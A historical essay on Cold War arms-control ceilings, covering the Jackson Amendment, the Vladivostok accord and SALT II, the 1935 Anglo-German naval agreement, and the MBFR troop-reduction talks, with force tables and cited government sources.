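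Jackson's better reason for leaving out American aircraft in Europe was that they were mainly there to defend allies with conventional weapons, and Washington and Moscow would be bargaining over that defence without the allies' full participation. If the aircraft counted, so should the Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers that threatened Europe, and Jackson thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in those weapons. He wanted to leave all of these to talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

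The allies' weapons raised the same difficulty. Britain had four missile submarines, France was building five, and the United States had 41, for a total of 50. During the first SALT talks, the Soviet Union had asked to raise its limit of 62 if the Western total went above 50, and the United States had refused. Fulbright agreed that a treaty between two countries should not limit the forces of other countries, but he thought that anyone comparing the two sides should take the British and French forces into account, since the Soviet Union had no allies with strategic nuclear forces.

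### Equal totals or a new unequal bargain

The next round of talks opened in November 1972. In 1973 the American delegation proposed equal totals for ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, much as Jackson wanted. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its higher ceilings and to be compensated for the American aircraft within range of its territory.

The alternative to equality, which Kissinger had proposed to Nixon in March 1973, was another bargain of offsetting asymmetries. The Soviet Union would keep more launchers, and the United States would be allowed more missiles with MIRVs. This was attractive because the United States had no plans to build hundreds of new launchers, so a right to match the Soviet total was of little use, while a tight limit on Soviet MIRVs would address the main threat to American silos. But it would write American inferiority in launchers into a second agreement,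 in return for a limit on warheads that was much harder to verify.

Kissinger, by then secretary of state, offered in Moscow in March 1974 to extend the unequal launcher ceilings in return for an American advantage in missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev suggested 1,100 such missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. The United States would not have had to cut its programme of roughly 1,000, but the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any, so its limit would not have constrained it for years. The United States would have accepted a Soviet lead of 648 in launchers in exchange for a lead of 100 in missiles with MIRVs.

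Officials in Washington disagreed over whether to seek a better bargain of this kind. Kissinger favoured it, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted equal totals. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, resigned in June 1974. Nixon and Brezhnev failed to settle the matter at their summit that summer. Afterwards Kissinger publicly asked what strategic superiority could mean at such levels of weapons, a point close to the one Fulbright had argued two years before.

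### Jackson's lower ceilings

In the 1972 debate, Jackson called his amendment a "golden opportunity" for the Soviet Union to stop at American levels; he did not want the United States to build up to the Soviet level. The Soviets could build fewer submarines than the 62 they were allowed and dismantle some of their 1,618 ICBMs, many of which he said were obsolete. Matching the American total of 1,054 would have meant scrapping 564. The CIA counted only 209 old launchers, so at least 355 of the missiles scrapped would have been modern.

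In April 1974 Jackson proposed going lower, to 1,760 for each side: 800 ICBMs, 560 submarine-launched missiles and 400 long-range bombers. We can estimate the cuts by comparing these limits with American forces in 1972 and with what the Soviet Union would have had after trading in its old launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Jackson's limit | American cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
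| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,408 | 800 | 254 | 608 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 950 | 560 | 96 | 390 |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 145 | 400 | about 50 | 0 |
| Total | about 2,160 | about 2,500 | 1,760 | about 400 | about 1,000 |

The plan was a good answer to the charge that equal ceilings must allow a buildup, since its missile limits were below what either side had. The only increase it allowed was about 255 Soviet bombers. But it would have required the Soviet Union to give up about two and a half times as many weapons as the United States, and most of its advantage in large land-based missiles. Japan's proposal for a common limit had run into the same difficulty in 1934. Jackson offered Moscow little in return beyond the American cuts, and it is hard to see why Brezhnev would have accepted.

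### How much did the amendment change?

In October 1974 Kissinger explored both kinds of bargain with Brezhnev. Gerald Ford, who had become president in August, preferred equal totals. At Vladivostok in November Brezhnev accepted an equal ceiling of 2,400 and stopped asking for compensation for American bases and allied submarines.

The American preference for equality predated the amendment. Ervin said during the debate that every official who had testified on the subject to the Armed Services Committee was unwilling to accept limits like those of the Interim Agreement in a permanent treaty. The Joint Chiefs would very probably have asked for equal totals in 1974 even without the amendment, and it did not stop Kissinger from pursuing unequal totals.

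The Jackson Amendment probably had its main effect on what the Senate could be expected to approve. Kissinger's bargain would have needed 67 votes in a full Senate, and 49 senators had backed Jackson in 1972 without supporting any looser version, a serious obstacle even after two years of turnover. The amendment also strengthened Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs, who could point out that Congress had asked for the position they recommended.

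Jackson also influenced the choice of negotiators. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* lists the topics of Nixon's conversations on the day he signed the resolution, including the amendment, the chief negotiator Gerard Smith, his colleague Raymond Garthoff, leaks and a "possible firing". It does not record what Nixon decided or why. But Smith left in early 1973, and General Edward Rowny, whom Jackson favoured, became the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks.

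Military advice and the amendment together explain why Washington held out for equality, but they would not have produced an agreement without the Soviet concession. Symington had told the Senate that there was "no chance whatever" of a meaningful agreement if the word "intercontinental" stayed in the amendment. It stayed, and two years later Brezhnev agreed to equal totals that left out the American aircraft based abroad. The amendment would deserve less of the credit for Washington's position if the records of Ford's decision showed that he had rejected the unequal bargain on its military merits, without much thought of the Senate.

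Muskie's warning was harder to dismiss than Symington's. He had conceded that a demand for equal numbers might succeed, but warned that both sides would build up to the agreed level. The ceiling of 2,400 was about 240 above the number of launchers and bombers that the United States had in service in 1972.

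## Ceilings set above current forces: Vladivostok and SALT II

In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed to the equal ceilings that Jackson had demanded. Their joint statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), entitled each side to "a certain agreed aggregate number" of weapons without giving the number. Ford announced the figures on 2 December. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers) and could put MIRVs on 1,320 of its missiles.

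The limits would run from October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, to the end of 1985. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons, but the Interim Agreement's bans on new fixed silos and on converting light ones for heavy missiles would continue. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its roughly 300 heavy missiles. The total included mobile missiles but not American aircraft based abroad or British and French forces. The two governments promised to begin talks by 1980–81 on further limits and "possible reductions".

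### Forces, plans and headroom

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, late 1974 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Headroom under 2,400 | 100 | −100 |
| Delivery vehicles planned for the 1980s | about 2,000 | about 2,500 |
| Ceiling minus plans | 400 | −100 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, late 1974 | fewer than 1,046 | few or none |
| Headroom under 1,320 | more than 274 | about 1,320 |
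| Missiles with MIRVs planned | 1,450 by 1983 | 610 to 1,000 or more |
| Ceiling minus plans | −130 | at most 710 |

The 1974 totals for delivery vehicles and the American plan for 1,450 missiles with MIRVs come from *SALT Fact Sheet* (1974), which Kissinger's aides Lodal and Sonnenfeldt drafted for newspaper editors. The other plans come from the minutes of the National Security Council meeting of 7 October 1974, which the State Department published. The figure of 1,046 is the planned total of 550 Minuteman and 496 Poseidon missiles, which the United States was still installing.

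Kissinger told the meeting that the United States planned to have 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 740 submarine missiles and 240 new B-1 bombers by the mid-1980s, or about 2,000 delivery vehicles. Schlesinger said the country could reach 2,600 by keeping its old bombers and submarines alongside the new ones, for about a billion dollars a year.

Soviet plans for MIRVs were harder to establish. Carl Duckett of the CIA said there was firm evidence for only 610 missiles, though he did not predict that the Soviet Union would stop there. Kissinger thought the Soviets must want more than 700, because they had turned down a limit of 700 that summer. By December he was treating 1,000, which they had once asked for, as their minimum.

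The limit on delivery vehicles therefore reduced planned Soviet forces slightly and did not affect American plans. The limit on MIRVs reduced planned American forces by about 9 percent and may not have affected Soviet plans.

### Why the limit settled near the Soviet level

The Soviet Union planned to have about 2,500 delivery vehicles and the United States about 2,000. Any equal ceiling between those totals would split the difference of 500 into Soviet cuts and unused American room. A ceiling of 2,000 would have required the Soviet Union to give up all 500. Under the ceiling of 2,400, it gave up 100, and the United States was allowed 400 more than it planned to have.

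Schlesinger preferred 2,000 or 2,200, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown, wanted the totals to go down, but the side that has to make the cuts can refuse them. Kissinger told the October meeting that an equal ceiling of 2,500 might be possible within a year, that 2,200 to 2,300 "may be achievable", and that much lower numbers would require the threat of a massive American buildup. Ford could hardly make that threat, since Congress had just cut his defence budget. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1974), Kissinger said after the summit that the United States could likewise have obtained a lower limit on MIRVs only by starting a big programme.

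High ceilings also let each government avoid a dispute with its own military leaders, who wanted permission for weapons they had no plans to build. Schlesinger conceded that Congress might not pay for more than 2,000 delivery vehicles but said that the United States should have the right to them. Ford asked what use the right would be without a programme or the money. At Vladivostok the Americans proposed a limit of 200 on heavy missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger recalled the Soviet side replying that it planned no more than that, but that its generals would not give up the right to more.

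Once the ceiling was in place, American officials began to treat the gap between their forces and the ceiling as a shortfall. Ford told the council on 2 December that they had to fight "to keep our forces up to the agreed level". That evening he told reporters that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling", according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974). Kissinger said that if Congress refused to pay for the forces, the result would be "perceived inferiority". He also thought the Soviet Union might lose interest in a treaty if it concluded that the Americans could not reach their limits.

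The bargaining had kept weapons in service even before there was a ceiling. Kissinger said in October that the United States was keeping some 50 old ICBMs and 200 old B-52 bombers until it had an agreement, although it would rather have retired them to save money. These weapons made up more than a tenth of the American force.

### Criticism from both directions

Helen Thomas, a wire-service reporter, told Ford in the first question on 2 December that the pact allowed the nuclear buildup to go ahead. Ford denied it and said the agreement capped future buildups. A week later Aviation Week (1974), a trade magazine not especially sympathetic to disarmament, concluded in an editorial that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated". In January 1975 Senators Edward Kennedy, Walter Mondale and Charles Mathias introduced a resolution that supported the accord but urged the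 government to seek lower levels.

In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law journal article, Firmage and Henry made the arms controllers' case in more detail. They welcomed the ceiling on delivery vehicles but objected that the accord barely restrained MIRVs and scheduled no reductions. The Soviet Union had 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles and could have 6,700 or more by 1985 under the accord. They proposed that both sides phase out all land-based missiles.

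Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had made a version of this criticism inside the government. At the October meeting he warned against an agreement that would "just ratify the programs on the two sides", which he thought would reward the Soviet military.

Hawks concentrated on throw weight, the payload a missile can lift. Soviet missiles had about twice the throw weight of American ones, and the accord did not limit it. On 2 December the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial headed "Whose Triumph?", and Ford complained about it that morning. Schlesinger told him that Jackson's wing was feeding the criticism. But Schlesinger had made much the same argument in October, warning that Soviet throw weight could eventually support 15,000 warheads.

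The two groups of critics shared some concerns despite their political differences. Firmage and Henry also worried about Soviet throw weight. Paul Nitze, by 1979 a leading opponent of SALT II, complained that its limits were "so high as to have nothing to do with effective arms control", in a passage collected in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979). He wanted lower Soviet forces, which a high equal ceiling did not provide.

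Ford answered the hawks that the United States was free to increase its own throw weight. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted that the existing Minuteman silos could hold a missile with three times the payload. When a reporter asked whether he would call that an arms race, Ford said it would be an attempt to achieve equality. In answering the complaint about Soviet advantage, he conceded much of the complaint about a buildup, because the remedy for the imbalance was to build larger missiles.

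Kissinger (1974) gave a better reply in *The Vladivostok Agreement*, a paper the administration sent to editorial writers and members of Congress. He said that improved accuracy would make silos on both sides vulnerable within ten years, whatever the throw weight. The United States could respond by moving more of its missiles to sea, but it would not match Soviet throw weight merely to be equal in every category.

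### The claim that the ceilings were below expected forces

Ford defended the ceilings mainly by arguing that they were "well below" the forces each side would otherwise have had. He told the National Security Council that the intelligence agencies' minimum, median and maximum estimates were all above the limits. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said this was also true of MIRVs, but warned that many of the projections rested on judgment and "might be open to attack".

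Two months earlier Kissinger had called 2,500 a good working number for the Soviet programme, so the ceiling of 2,400 was only 4 percent lower. For MIRVs, Duckett had firm evidence for less than half the number the ceiling allowed. The forecasts may have been reasonable guesses about Soviet forces without any agreement after 1977, but the October figures did not justify describing the ceilings as "well below" them.

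Officials were also careful about what they said on cost. Ford and Schlesinger had suggested that spending on strategic weapons would probably not rise after adjusting for inflation. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's draft said instead that the agreement did not make the United States spend more than it had planned, which they called a "less arguable" statement. They advised against handing out transcripts of Ford's and Schlesinger's press conferences, which contained some inaccuracies. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported that Kissinger warned Congress on 7 December that a divisive debate would persuade Moscow that better relations faced insuperable difficulties in Washington.

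In his paper, Kissinger expected the United States to have roughly 11,000 warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union 8,000 to 9,000 if the accord held. Without an accord, he put the Soviet total at between 11,000 and 20,000.

### The proposal of March 1977

Turning the accord into a treaty took almost five years. The main disputes were over cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. The United States led in cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and some American officials thought the Backfire could reach the United States. An American paper of late 1975, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, proposed leaving the Backfire and most cruise missiles without limits for now, but Ford left office without a treaty.

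Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 determined to get lower levels than those set at Vladivostok, according to the State Department. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a proposal for deep cuts to Moscow.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1,200 |
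| ICBMs with MIRVs | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Heavy ICBMs (Soviet only) | about 300 | 150 | about 300 |

The equal limits would have required unequal cuts. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap at least 500 delivery vehicles and about half of its heavy missiles. The United States already planned to come down to about 2,000 delivery vehicles, and 550 was exactly the number of Minuteman missiles it had equipped with MIRVs. Its main sacrifice would have been the MX, a large new missile still in development, because the proposal banned new types of ICBM.

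Brezhnev rejected the plan within days. He also rejected a fallback under which the two sides would adopt the Vladivostok numbers and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later.

This outcome supports Kissinger's view that the Soviet Union would not accept much lower ceilings unless it faced an American buildup. But it was a poor test, because Carter's government had been in office for only two months, had announced its aims in public, and was asking Moscow to reopen a bargain that Brezhnev had already defended to his own military. Kissinger had predicted in 1974 that once a ceiling existed, talks on reductions were "certain to be much easier". In 1977 the ceiling made reductions harder to negotiate, because Soviet leaders regarded 2,400 as settled and anything lower as a new demand.

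### SALT II and the step down to 2,250

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* initially keeps the ceiling of 2,400, then lowers it to 2,250 from 1 January 1981, with the reductions to be finished by the end of that year. Within the total, it allows each side a combined 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these can be missiles, and no more than 820 can be ICBMs.

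The treaty also set some limits on warheads. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. A new ICBM could carry at most ten, and a submarine missile at most 14. Bombers with cruise missiles could carry an average of at most 28 each.

The limits were generous. A country that filled every place with the largest load allowed for that kind of weapon would have 8,200 warheads on ICBMs, 5,320 on submarine missiles and 3,360 on bombers. One warhead on each of the other 930 delivery vehicles would bring the total to about 17,800. Neither side could reach that number, because many existing missiles had to carry fewer warheads than the maximum, but it is well above what either side planned.

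When SALT II was signed, the United States declared 2,283 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 2,504. Reducing both totals to 2,250 would have been a real but modest cut, removing 254 Soviet delivery vehicles and 33 American ones. The American total included more than 200 bombers in storage.

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the treaty never came into force. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that Carter, Brezhnev and later Reagan each said his country would observe the limits as long as the other did. This informal arrangement lasted until May 1986, when Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitment and said that future American decisions would no longer depend on SALT.

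### What the two sides built

The table's figures for delivery vehicles come from Lodal and Sonnenfeldt for 1974 and from the two governments' declarations for 1979. The figures for Soviet delivery vehicles in the 1980s come from the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986). Warhead totals are approximate, particularly for bombers, whose loads vary.

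| | Late 1974 | 1979 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American delivery vehicles | 2,300 | 2,283 | about 2,000 in service |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | 2,500 | 2,504 | about 2,500 |
| American missiles with MIRVs | fewer than 1,046 | 1,046 | 1,198 |
| Soviet missiles with MIRVs | few or none | 752 | about 1,130 |
| American warheads | about 8,000 | about 9,200 | about 11,000 |
| Soviet warheads | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | about 10,000 |

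The Soviet total of delivery vehicles hardly changed in twelve years, and the American total fell. The number of warheads, meanwhile, roughly doubled, from about 10,500 to 21,000. Reagan later complained that the SALT agreements had codified a very major buildup, which was true of warheads but not of delivery vehicles, the weapons that the main ceiling counted.

Kissinger's forecast was about right for the United States, but the Soviet Union had at least 1,000 more warheads than he had said it would under the accord. Firmage and Henry, who had warned of 6,700 land-based Soviet warheads, were closer. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six and 150 SS-17s with four, for a total of 5,840 warheads. About 580 older or single-warhead missiles brought the land-based total to about 6,400.

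The upper end of Kissinger's forecast for a world without limits, 20,000 Soviet warheads by 1985, looks far too high. According to the US National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (September 1986), the Soviet Union was very unlikely to pass 20,000 even by 1996, even if it made a deliberate effort to exceed SALT. To pass that number, it would have to take nuclear material from its other weapons, cut the output of its power stations, or both.

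### Growth the ceilings caused and growth they allowed

One check on the charge of a licensed buildup is whether each side built more than it had planned before Vladivostok.

The United States did not build up to the equal ceiling, contrary to the prediction that the side with fewer launchers would do so. In October 1974 it planned to have about 2,000 delivery vehicles and 1,450 missiles with MIRVs. In 1985 it had about 2,000 delivery vehicles and 1,198 missiles with MIRVs. Ford had spoken of an obligation to stay up to the ceiling, but this had no visible effect on the total, and the country retired its old bombers and submarines as they wore out. The likely reason is that Congress would not pay for more launchers, a problem Ford himself had raised when he asked what a right was worth without the money to use it.

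For a time, SALT II's limit on MIRVs held American forces down. In 1985 a new Trident submarine with 24 missiles was about to take the total to 1,214, which was 14 over the limit. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but he decided to dismantle an older submarine with 16 missiles to make room for the new one.

The Soviet record on delivery vehicles is similar. The Soviet Union kept its total at the level it had planned and removed older SS-11 missiles as it deployed the new mobile SS-25. Without limits, it could have kept both.

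Soviet MIRVs are harder to interpret. By 1979 the Soviet Union had 608 land-based missiles with MIRVs, almost exactly the 610 for which Duckett had found firm evidence. It then added 210 more and stopped at 818, two below the limit of 820. It may have treated the limit as a target and built up to it, or it may equally have wanted more missiles and been stopped by the limit. Its forces would have ended up just under the limit in either case.

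Moscow's request before there was a ceiling favours the second reading, that the ceiling held the Soviet programme back. In March 1974 Brezhnev asked for 1,000 missiles with MIRVs in a five-year agreement, and he told Kissinger that the Soviet Union would not test MIRVs on submarine missiles until late in the decade. Most of the 1,000 must therefore have been land-based, and 818 is well short of that. This is not conclusive, because governments ask for rights they do not intend to use, as the Soviet generals did at Vladivostok. Soviet planning documents from 1973 and 1974 would settle the question if they gave the number of silos to be converted. A plan for 1,000 would suggest that the ceiling held the programme back, while one for about 600 would suggest that it led Moscow to convert more silos than it had intended.

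One rule in the treaty probably encouraged more warheads. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the two sides agreed to count every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs as having them. NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979) prints the agreed statement. The Soviet Union had put single warheads on some of its SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. These counted toward the MIRV limit anyway, so the Soviet Union gained nothing by leaving them with one warhead, and by the mid-1980s it had replaced them with versions that carried six or ten. It may have planned to do so anyway, since the newer versions were also more accurate.

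The limits on warheads per missile, by contrast, were set below what some missiles could carry. A heavy Soviet missile had enough throw weight for 20 or more small warheads, but the treaty limited it to ten. In April 1986, however, the Director of Central Intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had deployed some missiles with more warheads than they had released in tests, although the agencies disagreed about this.

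Forecasts of Soviet forces without the ceilings, which ended in 1986, also suggest that the ceilings were not holding back a much larger programme. The National Intelligence Council projected about 12,000 Soviet warheads in 1990 within the SALT II limits and between 12,000 and 14,000 without them, and said that there might be "little appreciable difference". On these figures, the treaty was preventing at most 2,000 warheads, or one in seven. The estimate is unlikely to have understated the difference, because the Joint Chiefs had told the agencies to assume that the Soviet Union would choose to expand.

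The evidence is against both strong claims made in 1974. Most of the growth in warheads came from missiles that both sides were already building or testing before the summit, not from the ceilings. The ceilings did not prevent a huge Soviet expansion either. They fixed the number of delivery vehicles at about the level the larger side wanted and left each side to fill them. Aviation Week's verdict from December 1974 has proved more accurate than those of the accord's supporters or its sharpest critics.

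### Germany's 35 percent of the British fleet

In 1935, Britain had accepted a ceiling much further above existing forces. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the German navy six battleships, six cruisers and 24 small craft, about 108,000 tons in all, and no submarines. In notes exchanged in London on 18 June, Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet of up to 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. For submarines the limit was 45 percent, but Germany could claim parity if it decided circumstances required it.

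British tonnage was around 1.2 million, so Germany's 35 percent came to roughly 420,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles limit. The Vladivostok ceiling on delivery vehicles was 4 percent above the American force. The German ceiling was unequal, unlike the American one, but the charge that a ceiling licenses a buildup depends on how much room it leaves to build, and Germany had far more.

The British government defended the agreement by comparing it with what Germany would otherwise do, as Ford later did with Vladivostok. Germany had announced in March 1935 that it was rearming on land and in the air, and had told Britain it was building submarines. If it was going to build a fleet anyway, a promise to stop at 35 percent was better than none. That limit would leave Britain a much larger margin than in 1914, when the German battle fleet had been over half the size of the British one.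 Admiral Beatty, a wartime commander of the British fleet, told the House of Lords that Britain should be thankful to have avoided an arms race with at least one country.

Winston Churchill, then a backbench member of Parliament, replied that a revived German fleet would tie the Royal Navy to the North Sea and leave Japan freer in the Pacific. The French government objected that Britain had approved a breach of Versailles without consulting the other signatories.

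Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the agreement. It had decided to build submarines before the agreement allowed them, and its shipyards had been preparing parts in secret. When war began in September 1939, Germany had two new battleships, three smaller armoured ships and 57 submarines. Two larger battleships, the Bismarck and the Tirpitz, were still under construction, and each was thousands of tons heavier than the 35,000 tons Germany had declared. The fleet's total tonnage remained well under 35 percent of Britain's.

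How much Germany built depended on its shipyards and on competition from the army and air force for steel and labour. The ceiling did not determine it, just as a ceiling did not determine the number of American launchers after 1974. The agreement still mattered because Germany could now build openly, and Britain could no longer object to ships it had agreed to. The British argument also assumed that nobody would try to enforce Versailles. That was probably true, though the agreement itself made enforcement less likely.

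The two cases differ most in how governments acted as the limits approached. The superpowers retired old missiles and submarines to stay within SALT II for several years, though neither was legally bound to make the reductions it required. Germany claimed submarine parity in December 1938, and in January 1939 Hitler approved plans for a fleet far larger than the agreement allowed. He renounced the agreement on 28 April, years before German shipyards could have reached the 35 percent limit.

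## Equal ceilings reached by unequal cuts: conventional forces in Europe

The Vladivostok ceilings were close to what the Soviet Union already had, so equality required it to give up little. In Central Europe, NATO wanted equal ceilings well below the Soviet side's existing level. On 30 October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe, opened talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO called the talks Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), but the Pact kept "balanced" out of the official title because it implied that both sides should come down to the same level.

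Neither side was in a hurry to reach an agreement, because both could benefit from negotiating even without one. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that the Pact joined the talks in exchange for a separate conference on European security. The Nixon administration used the talks as an argument against senators who wanted to bring American troops home without getting anything in return.

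### The two proposals

Each alliance presented a plan in November 1973. The Pact proposed that both sides cut their forces by the same percentage, about 17 percent over three years. NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. By NATO's count, the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000.

| Ground troops | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Pact troops per 100 NATO troops | Total removed |
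|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cuts | 925,000 | 777,000 | 119 | |
| After a 17 percent cut by each side | 768,000 | 645,000 | 119 | 289,000 |
| Under a common ceiling of 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 100 | 302,000 |

An equal percentage cut, here 17 percent, keeps the ratio between the two forces the same. The Pact's lead would have shrunk from 148,000 troops to 123,000, but it would still have had 19 percent more troops than NATO. The common ceiling would have eliminated the lead by cutting 225,000 Pact troops (24 percent) and 77,000 NATO troops (10 percent). The two plans would have removed nearly the same number of soldiers in total, so the alliances were arguing about how to divide the cuts between them.

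The first phase of NATO's plan followed the Pact's rule. The United States would withdraw 29,000 troops and the Soviet Union 68,000, about 15 percent of what each had in the area. But the Soviet Union had to withdraw a tank army with its 1,700 tanks, while the Americans could leave their equipment behind. Documents in the State Department's *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977* show that Kissinger doubted any Soviet negotiator could persuade the Politburo to accept such terms. In August 1973 he told Dobrynin that a common ceiling might require cuts of 10 to 12 percent by NATO and 14 percent by the Pact, which was "not a big gap". The gap was much bigger in the figures NATO presented in November.

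The two superpowers came close to agreeing on a first step. In February 1974 Dobrynin suggested that each might cut its forces by 8 percent, and Kissinger wanted at least 10, according to the State Department. The final goal was harder to agree on. A Soviet letter of September 1973 called equal percentages "just and realistic" and said that reductions should not upset the existing balance. In October 1973 American intelligence predicted that Moscow would reject a common ceiling as the aim of later talks.

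Pact officials argued that the existing forces must be in balance because Central Europe had gone three decades without a war. Those decades showed that peace was possible at the existing ratio, but not that a more equal ratio would endanger it. NATO was worried about a Soviet attack, and its disadvantage was greater in tanks than in troops. The CIA (1976) counted 18,400 Pact tanks and 9,000 NATO tanks in the area.

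NATO also emphasized geography, since Soviet troops who withdrew would be much closer to the front than Americans who went home across the Atlantic. This was a good argument for limiting Soviet forces, but it fit awkwardly with equal ceilings. Some Western critics of MBFR pointed out that if the Soviet Union could reinforce faster, equal numbers in peacetime would leave NATO weaker in a war. NATO should have asked for the larger force, by the reasoning American diplomats had used against Japan in 1934.

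In December 1975 NATO tried to make unequal cuts more acceptable by offering to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads, 54 aircraft and 36 missile launchers in exchange for the withdrawal of Soviet troops and tanks. The two sides' unequal cuts were meant to offset each other. The Soviet Union replied with a plan for small American and Soviet withdrawals, followed by further cuts that would bring every participant's total reduction to the same percentage. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft warned President Ford that the plan would codify the Pact's lead. The plan also required each superpower to remove 300 tanks, which by the CIA's count would have slightly increased the Pact's advantage, from 2.04 tanks for each NATO tank to 2.08.

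The alliances also disagreed about whether to limit individual countries. NATO wanted a single ceiling for each alliance, so that one member could make up for another's cuts. The Pact wanted national ceilings, mainly to restrain West Germany, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should provide more than half of its alliance's forces there, and the Pact proposed a similar rule the following year.

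### Why the number of Eastern troops mattered so much

The Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976, when it said it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO counted about 791,000 of its own and about 960,000 for the Pact. The number of troops the Pact would have to cut therefore depended on whose count was used as well as on the rule for reductions.

| Cut required of the Pact | By NATO's count | By the Pact's count | Difference |
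|---|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 163,000 | 137,000 | 26,000 |
| Common ceiling of 700,000 | 260,000 | 105,000 | 155,000 |

Counting 100 more soldiers adds 17 to the required cut under the percentage rule, but 100 under a common ceiling, because every soldier above the ceiling must be removed. The Pact could therefore say that the alliances did not need to agree on numbers first, while NATO insisted that they did.

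American officials had discovered the problem before the talks began. In July 1973 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet troops in the area from 390,000 to 460,000. Washington was then considering an equal ceiling on troops stationed outside their own countries. The new estimate raised the Soviet cut under that plan from 83,000 to 153,000, while the American cut stayed at 34,000. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that such unequal cuts made the proposal "ridiculous".

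In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000 in principle, on condition that NATO accept the Pact's own figures. On those figures, the ceiling required a smaller Eastern cut than the Pact had originally proposed, so the concession was smaller than it looked. The Pact still rejected NATO's count, which would have required larger Eastern cuts to reach the same ceiling.

Some of the gap probably came from different counting rules. According to Brady, NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted people whose jobs it considered normal for ground forces. Pact negotiators had argued for leaving out soldiers whose work civilians did in NATO countries. That was reasonable if the aim was to compare fighting strength, but the Pact would not provide the division-by-division figures that might have explained the gap. It said NATO was using the issue to collect intelligence.

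The Western estimates were uncertain too, as the CIA's 1973 revision had shown. The best evidence for them came in July 1988, when the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Pact colleagues that they had to publish truthful figures because the enemy already knew the real ones to within tens of thousands of men, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). This suggests that Western estimates were broadly right by 1988 but does not prove that they were right in 1976.

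New figures in 1980 left the gap at about 150,000. In its draft treaty, NATO (1982) put the 700,000 figure in brackets until the two sides could agree on the data. They never did, and the MBFR talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

### What changed under Gorbachev

In December 1985, the year he became Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev told his arms negotiators that he wanted "real reductions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*. Three years later he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* put the cut at more than 10 percent of the Soviet army. Gorbachev did not make these reductions conditional on NATO reductions, although the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers urged the West to follow.

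In January 1989 the Pact published new figures and said they showed rough parity. NATO's commander, General John Galvin, disagreed, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported. But the Pact now acknowledged a large lead in tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed both sides' counts for Europe as a whole. The Pact counted 59,470 tanks of its own and 30,690 of NATO's, while NATO counted 51,500 Pact tanks and 16,424 of its own. The Pact's claim of parity depended on other weapons, such as helicopters, in which it said NATO led.

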